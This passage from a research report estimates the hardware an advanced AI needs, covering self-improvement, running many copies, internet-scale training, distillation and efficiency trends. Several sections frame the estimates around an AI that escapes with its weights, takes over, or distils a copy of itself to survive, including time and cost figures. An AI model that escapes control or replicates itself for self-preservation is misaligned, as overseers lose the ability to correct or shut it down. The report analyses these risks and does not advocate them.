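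They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% since coding agents appeared, so one point of improvement leads to about 0.6 of a further point. This is a k of 0.6 in the formula from the section on early writers, which means the initial point grows to about 2.5 in total and then stops. However, they believe the figure has been rising, and two of them write in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list possible shortages of data, computation and experiments, but don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

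All of these numbers come from companies with large and growing stocks of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computation OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. They also cite evidence that training methods improve more slowly at small scale, by about 1.5 times a year compared with 2.5 times at the frontier. An AI on one server would do all its work at small scale. It would also have to apply its findings on the same server. To finish the 2025 frontier run in 100 days on eight H100s, it would need methods about 18,000 times more efficient.

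### The training cluster can run many copies

After a successful training run, a company with a large cluster has far more hardware than it needs to run the model. In 2022 the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies might defeat humanity even if none were smarter than a person.

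In the earlier example, the computation used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could run only about 38,000 copies for a year at 50 tokens per second each, whatever the model's size. To reach 300 million copies, training would have to use about 8,000 times as much computation relative to the model's size, or each copy would have to process far fewer tokens. Human learning leaves no comparable surplus, since a brain may learn for twenty years and then work for forty.

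Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a lower figure than Karnofsky. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, given the clusters projected for about 2027. He also expects each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Reasoning models make the number of copies a less reliable guide to how much work they can do. If a model has to write a hundred times more text to solve a hard problem, the same cluster solves a hundredth as many problems. A developer that rents its hardware might also spend its whole budget on training, though a successful model should make it easy to raise more money. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, argues that hundreds of millions of new workers probably wouldn't be useful in most parts of the economy, but that an AI takeover wouldn't require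 that many.

In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman points out that some of a cluster's computation can go towards training larger AIs instead of running copies. He also notes that software, unlike hardware, can be copied freely. In early accounts of a hardware overhang, the spare computers sat on desks all over the world, where a small program could reach them. Today the largest surplus is in the data centre that trained the model, and an AI that escapes with only its weights loses access to it.

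### Training across the internet

An escaped AI, or a group of volunteers, might try to replace the cluster with many scattered machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training across several distant data centres owned by one company. Company sites can have fast dedicated links, but for everyone else the main difficulty is home connections.

In the simplest method of training a model across many machines, each machine holds a full copy of the model, trains on different text and exchanges its adjustments with the others after each step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, with almost all of that time spent exchanging adjustments.

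A method called DiLoCo lets each machine train alone for up to 500 steps before it exchanges anything. Developers also round the adjustments to a few bits and send only the largest ones. But splitting up training this way wastes computation, about a third of it when going from one group of machines to eight. Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

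Lidin and colleagues used these techniques to train Covenant-72B, in what they describe as the largest training run of this kind. Each participant trained for 30 steps at a time and compressed its adjustments more than 146-fold. Anyone could join, so a program tested whether each contribution improved the model and left out those that scored badly. The finished model scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam questions, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests.

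Each participant, however, needed at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs rather than a home computer, because each had to hold and train the entire model. Volunteers can use gaming cards only if the system splits the model so that each card trains a few layers. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way through a volunteer network.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines, because most of them can generate attempts at tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a few others adjust the weights. More than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters. This may be the most practical way for an AI with access to many weak computers to improve itself.

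Building a frontier model from scratch would take far more machines. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation of a 2025 frontier run. Epoch found that internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts this will happen this decade, because the organisers would have to find so much hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. To complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, an AI would need about 700,000 gaming cards running continuously, or over four million if distributing the work made it six times less efficient.

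## Distillation: moving a large model's ability into a small one

An AI that cannot afford to build a frontier model may still be able to pass on some of its ability to a much smaller one through distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). AI companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, and the best students run on a single gaming graphics card.

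### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

An ordinary label gives only the right answer. A trained network gives some probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities it gives to wrong answers also contain information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network is very unlikely to mistake it for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot. A small "student" network trained to match these probabilities learns which things resemble each other.

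The probabilities of wrong answers are often so small that they hardly affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore soften them. A network first computes a raw score z for each answer, then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Higher values bring the probabilities closer together, as these invented scores show:

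| Answer | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.9% | 74.8% |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.09% | 18.4% |
| Carrot | −2 | 0.0006% | 6.8% |

The student computes its own probabilities q at the same temperature, and training reduces the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. If the correct answers are known, training can also include the ordinary loss:

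loss = w × T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher at temperature T) + (1 − w) × (ordinary loss at temperature 1)

The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the teacher's influence on the weights by about that much (400-fold at T = 20). Hinton and his co-authors got the best results by giving the ordinary loss a fairly low weight.

They tested the method on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one, with about half as many weights, made 146 errors after plain training but only 74 when it also learned from the large network's softened probabilities. In another test they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after the researchers corrected its bias towards treating 3s as very rare. It had learned to recognise them from the probabilities the teacher gave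 to "3" for images of other digits.

### Training on written answers

In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that a temperature of 1 worked best for language models, and that learning from the teacher's probabilities alone worked about as well as mixing in the ordinary loss.

However, storing the teacher's full probabilities for 4 billion tokens of text would take 800 terabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. Developers can instead store probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or run the teacher during training. Either way, the student normally has to use the same vocabulary as the teacher. Companies that sell access to a model also tend to hide most of its probabilities.

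In the simpler and more common method, the teacher generates answers to many questions, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. Each answer contains only the tokens the teacher sampled, but over many answers, those tokens appear about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply. Developers can also discard wrong answers, so the student trains on better answers than the teacher produces on average.

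A student trained this way learns only from text the teacher wrote. When it later makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text that was not in its training data. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts while the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a recipe that combines both methods. A 4-billion-parameter student first trains on 20,000 solutions from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. It then makes four attempts at each of 50,000 further problems, and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it token by token.

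The two stages measure the mismatch between student and teacher differently. The first penalises the student mainly for giving a low probability to text the teacher is likely to produce, while the second penalises it mainly for producing text to which the teacher gives a low probability. The second penalty suits a small model, which may be unable to learn all of the teacher's approaches but can learn to use a few of them reliably.

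### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known experiment on distilling reasoning is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 has 671 billion parameters and learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected 804,745 training examples, about 4.3 billion tokens at an average of 5,355 each. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. The other examples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and came partly from the data for an earlier model.

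DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models on these examples, without reinforcement learning. The table shows five of the six models. AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
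| Student, 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 70 billion | 35 GB | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1, the teacher | 336 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Not published | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME with a twentieth of the weights. The 70-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than the 32-billion one, probably because it started from a different family of models.

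DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, for over 10,000 steps. At 512 attempts per step, the model wrote more than 5 million answers of its own, yet it scored only 47.0% on AIME.

One reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt at a problem with the average of 16 attempts. If all 16 fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem about how to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. In distillation, the student can learn from a teacher's worked solution even if it would never have found that solution itself.

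DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A different 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, improved to 22.3% on AIME. Small models can therefore learn some reasoning without a teacher, but in these experiments they learned much less than distilled models.

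Better distillation soon overtook the scores in the table. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), published four months later by the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a student with 8 billion parameters that scored 74.4% on AIME 2024. It had a quarter as many weights as DeepSeek's 32-billion student. The Qwen team compared two ways of improving the same student after it had learned from a teacher's written answers:

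| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, best of 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | 55.0% | 90.0% | Not listed |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve at least once in 64 tries. On-policy distillation did this too, with a tenth of the compute, and also raised the share of problems the student could solve within 64 tries.

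### What a student costs

By the formula for training computation, one pass of a 32-billion student over 4.3 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three days on eight H100 GPUs at 40% of their peak speed. DeepSeek made two to three passes:

| Student | Computation per pass (FLOP) | Eight H100s, all passes | One gaming card, all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 7–10 hours | 11–16 days |
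| 7 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3–2 days | 7–11 weeks |
| 32 billion | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 6–9 days | 8–11 months |

The last column doesn't account for memory limits. Ordinary training of even the smallest student would nearly fill the card's memory, so the larger ones would need a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

Training a 32-billion-parameter model from random weights on a trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or almost two years on the same eight H100s. Good small models usually train on many trillions of tokens. DeepSeek avoided this computation by starting from models that other companies had already trained.

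Creating the training data with the teacher model also took DeepSeek about 5,000 GPU-hours, which it prices at $10,000. At the same $2 an hour, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student should cost between $2,300 and $3,500. R1's own reinforcement learning and data creation took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, on top of the much larger cost of training its base model.

On-policy distillation also requires the teacher to be available throughout training. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) notes that running R1 as the teacher would require at least one extra server. The mathematics model was instead trained with reinforcement learning, which took 13,109 GPU-hours and could run on a single eight-GPU server in about 68 days.

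Narrow tasks need far less compute. *RLiD* (2026) describes a student with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to complete household tasks in a text-based game. With reinforcement learning alone, the student took 11 to 14 GPU-hours to reach a success rate of 80–86%. After copying a teacher's successful decisions, it succeeded in at least 99% of new games, and a further 2.1 to 2.6 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning maintained that rate. These figures leave out the teacher's training, so the saving is largest when a teacher already exists.

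### When a teacher helps

Busbridge and colleagues studied that condition systematically. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using the teacher's full probabilities. Counting everything, the computation for a student with N_S parameters that learns from D_S tokens is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

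where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is the student's training, the middle term is the cost of running the teacher on the student's text, and the last is the teacher's own training.

Training a student with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the teacher is like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, running it on the same text takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times as much, and training it takes 5.9 × 10²³. With the total compute, a developer could instead train the 8-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way on 16 trillion tokens.

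Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training is the better choice if the teacher has to be trained first and will teach only one student. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is more efficient until the amount of text and computation reaches a limit that depends on the student's size. Beyond that limit, ordinary training does as well.

They also confirmed the "capacity gap". Improving the teacher helps the student at first, but beyond some point it makes the student worse, because the teacher's predictions become too hard to imitate. In their experiments, a teacher's size affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text.

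*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that, in distilling reasoning models, a teacher trained to give shorter answers produced worse students than another teacher of similar accuracy. A long solution may contain intermediate steps that a small model needs to see.

These scaling laws don't contradict DeepSeek's result. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well students predict ordinary web text, which is available without a teacher. Long, correct solutions to hard problems are much rarer, and R1 had to find many of them by trial and error. But according to the laws, training a large teacher just to obtain one small model saves no compute, so it doesn't make starting from minimal hardware any easier.

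Distillation therefore moves a large model's ability into a small one, but it doesn't show that the ability could have originated on small hardware. The 32-billion-parameter student fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits per weight and could write up to about 110 tokens a second there, but it exists because DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 GPUs and another company trained the base model. Once someone publishes such a student, though, anyone can copy it without paying for that earlier training.

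### What small students lose

An early study found that students could seem much more capable than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general exam questions, the students were no better than before, and sometimes worse. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors.

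Narrow imitation worked much better. A student model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question came close to ChatGPT on that type. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and much more varied dataset, or better base models.

Developers have since obtained both. DeepSeek used almost 30 times as much text as the largest dataset in that study, checked the answers and started from stronger base models. Its students' gains are real, since they were measured on tests with definite answers rather than by human impressions. But its data still focused on mathematics and code, where the students improved most.

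Some companies appear to collect far more. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, nearly four times the R1 dataset. Anthropic does not report how much the laboratories' models improved, so its account is evidence only of how much data a developer might gather.

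A small model can store only a limited number of facts, however much data it is trained on. At about 2 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter student can store around 8 gigabytes of knowledge, compared with 168 for R1. DeepSeek didn't publish tests of its students on obscure facts, but its table of larger models includes OpenAI's o1-mini, a cheaper relative of o1. O1-mini scored 63.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, against o1's 79.2%. On SimpleQA, which asks about little-known facts, it scored 7.0% against 47.0%. OpenAI hasn't said how large o1-mini is or whether it was distilled, so the comparison shows only that a model can be fairly good at mathematics and still do poorly on little-known facts.

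The smallest R1 student has a similar imbalance. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below GPT-4o on science questions and programming.

Long tasks may expose weaknesses that these tests miss. Almost all of DeepSeek's training examples consist of one question and one answer, and the company warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. The published tests of its students also consist of self-contained problems, whereas an agent has to take many steps and notice when one has gone wrong. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99% of the time and a student 98%, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. Over 100 steps, the teacher succeeds 37% of the time and the student 13%. Real agents can correct some errors, but a student that is worse at noticing them would fall further behind. A score near the teacher's on AIME is therefore weak evidence that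 a student could do the teacher's work in programming or research.

### Could an AI distil itself?

An AI with a server could probably make a smaller version of itself if it could download a suitable open-weight model to start from. By the earlier estimate, eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs can run about 100 copies of a model like Mistral Large 4 at up to 28 tokens a second each. At that speed, the copies could write 4.3 billion tokens of training data in 18 days, or in 36 days if they had to throw away half of their answers. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student model on eight H100s takes another six to nine days, so the whole project could take less than two months.

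A single workstation generating 15 tokens a second would take nine years to produce the same dataset. The AI could instead buy the answers from a commercial service for about $9,000 at Mistral's prices, or settle for a student with a narrower range of skills. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reports that distilling a very small student took about 16 hours on one H100.

An AI doesn't need access to its own weights to distill its ability into a smaller model, because the smaller model can learn from written answers alone. A company that protects a model's weights but sells large amounts of its output therefore still risks having the model partly copied.

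Making a student smaller is a different goal from making it better. To improve, a model needs training data that are better than its ordinary output. If it trains on a random sample of its own answers, it gains nothing on average, because each token appears in the sample as often as the model already predicts. Chance differences in the sample still change the weights and may make the model worse.

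Spending more computation on each answer can produce better training data. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter student's AIME score rose from 72.6% to 83.3%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student's from 28.9% to 52.7%. A model could train on the solutions that reach the most common answer until it usually finds that answer on the first attempt. AlphaGo Zero learned similarly from its own searches. A student can also surpass a teacher of its own size. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites two earlier studies in which same-sized students did about as well as their teachers or better.

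Voting eventually stops improving the model. Once the model gives the same answer in nearly every attempt, more attempts add little information, and if the most common answer is wrong, training on it makes the mistake harder to correct. To keep improving, the model needs an outside check, such as a program that tests its code, or harder problems that it can still sometimes solve.

It also needs a lot of computation for a small machine. R1 generated an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of competition problems. If a 32-billion-parameter student generated as many, an RTX 5090 would take about 84 minutes to run 64 attempts at one problem one after another. Running several at once would be faster, but the card would have to stop generating whenever it trained the student.

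### Would the student have the same aims?

If an AI distils itself to survive or to pursue some goal, training the student on its answers doesn't guarantee that the student will share that goal. The student learns to produce similar text in the situations that the data cover, and a large set of mathematics and programming solutions may contain little evidence of what the teacher would do with money, power or a chance to escape. The student also starts from a base model with its own tendencies, which may remain wherever the teacher's answers don't correct them.

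On the other hand, a student can learn more than its training examples appear to contain. Hinton's student recognised 3s even though it had seen none in training, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about 3s. A language model's full probabilities might pass on habits and preferences in a similar way. The digit experiment shows such transfer only for a visual category, which is much simpler than a goal.

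Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student will inherit its teacher's biases even if the text used for distillation is unbiased, but they did not test this. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) leaves the effect of distillation on a model's values and personality to future research.

The teacher could compare the student's behaviour with its own, but only on a sample of situations. If it tested 10,000 randomly chosen decisions and found no important difference, the student might still differ in as many as 3 decisions out of 10,000, at the 95% confidence limit. The test would also be weak evidence of how the student would behave in situations unlike those in the sample, such as the first time it ran without supervision. An AI that cared about its goals would therefore face much the same problem with its student as human developers face with their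 models, and might reasonably decide to keep control of the student or not to make one.

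## How fast efficiency gains shrink the hardware needed

Distillation passes a large model's ability to a small one, but someone has to build the large model first. Other gains don't require a larger model to learn from. Training methods improve, small models get better for their size, and chips usually get cheaper, so an ability that needs a data centre today may run on a gaming PC in a few years.

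### Four kinds of gain

Each kind of gain lowers a different cost:

| Source of gain | What it lowers | What it doesn't lower |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods and data | Training computation for a given ability | Memory needed to run a model of a given size |
| More ability per parameter | Running footprint, because a smaller model is enough | Training computation, if the smaller model has to train for longer |
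| Quantization (fewer bits per weight) | Memory and bandwidth needed to run a finished model | Number of weights |
| Better chips | Price of both running and training | Number of operations and bytes |

None of them matters much for program length, which was only a few hundred lines to begin with.

Chips improve the most slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in computation per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of 1.3. At these rates, a tenfold improvement takes between six and nine years. For buyers of gaming cards, the RTX 5090's recent price rise from $1,999 to at least $5,000 cancels about three and a half years of progress at 1.3 times a year. Memory has also grown slowly, from 24 gigabytes on NVIDIA's best gaming card in 2020 to 32 on the current one.

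### Estimates of the fall in training computation

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less computation a newer model needs to match an older one. If one model reaches a certain score with 10²⁴ FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10²³, the gain is tenfold. But companies often keep their training computation secret, and most tests become too easy within a few years, so few good pairs of models are available to compare.

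Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues made the most widely cited estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 with a formula that relates performance to model size, amount of training text and release date. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold reduction per year that most writers round to three. The study covered only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

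Epoch's later figure of six times a year comes from Ho and colleagues' work on combining many tests into one scale. They gave each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then estimated how much of the improvement came from more training computation and how much from better methods.

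Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also by Ho, gives uncertainty ranges for both studies. With updated data, the 2024 estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The later estimate ranges from 2 to 50 times a year across families of models. Two alternative calculations on the same data give central values of 10 and 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. Its author, Aaron Scher, measured how quickly the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability falls, which he calls catch-up progress. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, he listed the models that had reached the score with less training computation than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores he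 trusted most fell almost 60-fold a year.

The individual lines in Scher's full post range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. The steepest is based on six models released over seven months. A commenter argued that this spread made the method unreliable, but still predicted that developers would match one recent DeepSeek model with about 13 times less computation within a year. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

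### More ability per parameter

Training computation doesn't determine whether a finished model fits on a gaming card. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure ability per parameter more directly. They trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used them to estimate how large a model of the same kind would have to be to reach any given test score. A model's capability density is then

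density = parameters the reference design would need ÷ parameters the model has

A 4-billion-parameter model has a density of 3 if it performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would. Among 29 open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version of the study, described in Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score falls about elevenfold a year.

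Part of this gain comes from training small models for longer. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference model is trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on more text counts as denser even if its design is no better. The scaling formula from the section on large trained models gives an idea of how large this effect could be. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as an 82-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens, or a 23-billion-parameter model if the revised fit is used instead of the original. Longer training alone would therefore make the 8-billion-parameter model three to ten times denser, but would require 15 times as much training computation.

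Compressing a model does not necessarily make it denser either. Xiao and colleagues found that models made by pruning, which removes parts of a network, or by distillation usually had a lower density than the originals, because their ability had fallen proportionally more than their size.

The trend also seems to apply to skills more than to facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as when a little-known institution was founded. On 93 open-weight models, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If newer models stored facts more densely, they should have scored higher than older models of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, the densing law would have predicted a rise of 1.29 percentage points a month at a given size, but the measured rise was about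 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Li goes too far in presenting this as a refutation of the densing law, because the law concerns tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge. He also dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the link between size and knowledge look tighter than it is. His results do suggest that small models have become better at using information but can't store much more of it than before. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active per token.

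### Why the estimates differ

A third kind of estimate tracks the price of using a model. In *The Price of Progress*, discussed in the section on running costs, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given test result fell five- to tenfold a year. Tsinghua University reports that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell faster, from $20 at the end of 2022 to about 7.5 cents by August 2024, or roughly 28-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that prices have fallen at very different speeds for different tasks.

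| Estimate | What falls for a fixed ability | Reduction per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training computation | 2.7 times | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training computation | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Training computation, when catching up | 16–60 times | 2–3 months |
| Tsinghua University | Parameters | 11 times | 3.5 months |
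| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a model | 5–10 times | 4–5 months |

These figures overlap too much to multiply together. A smaller model needs less computation per training token and costs less to run, so one improvement can appear in all three measures. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Gundlach and colleagues' figure after they removed both effects, a factor of only about three per year. That is close to the 2024 estimate for training, but the two figures measure different things, because a company can lower the cost of running a model without making it easier to train.

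The three estimates for training also differ in what they count. The lowest leaves out gains from the later stages of training that teach a model to reason at length. Scher's estimate includes some of these gains, as well as gains from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold if the teacher's training is not counted. An AI without access to a better model could not achieve this gain.

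The measured gain also depends on the target score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold. If the target is easier, old methods can reach it with a little more computation, so new methods look less important. If the target is very hard, old methods might need an impossible amount of computation, so almost all of the improvement seems to come from the new methods.

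The estimates could also be biased because, as Parker Whitfill points out in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, companies with large computers may also have the best methods. The usual calculation then attributes some of the gains from methods to computers, so it underestimates progress in methods. If companies with little computation have better methods, it overestimates that progress. Ho accepts that this could be a serious error in his 2024 paper, with the true growth rate perhaps as much as nine times slower.

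Finally, much of the progress may come from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, compares Qwen3 with the older Llama 2. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and test-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. Qwen3 is more useful, but its developers prepared it for mathematics and programming, so tests of those subjects may exaggerate how much better it is than Llama 2 at everything else.

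Ho's own guess, with every stage of training included, is about ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. This assumption matters a great deal for an AI with only one machine, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

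Researchers first changed one modern component of a small transformer at a time, such as how it adjusts its weights or marks each token's position, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half of the computation. Combined with the switch from an older network design to the transformer, they reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate gains are multiplied. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokens raised the total to about 76. The 2024 estimate implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

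To find the rest, they compared transformers of different sizes with the older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For both designs, the loss followed the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so additional computation helped the transformer more. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles it.

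The formula gives the transformer a sevenfold efficiency advantage over the LSTM at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 levels of computation. When the formula is extrapolated to a typical notable model of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Hoffmann's team discovered a better balance between model size and training text, which multiplies the gain by another 3.7 and also matters more in large runs. All the other changes included in the estimate contribute a combined factor of only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

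For a developer training at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total efficiency gain over the same period could be only about 20-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues note that hardware improves about 32-fold in ten years, so a small developer may have gained more from better chips than from better methods.

The exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485 or about 36,000 times, even if the curves matched the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A more carefully tuned LSTM might also have done better. But in all these variations, most of the gain still came from the two changes that depend on scale.

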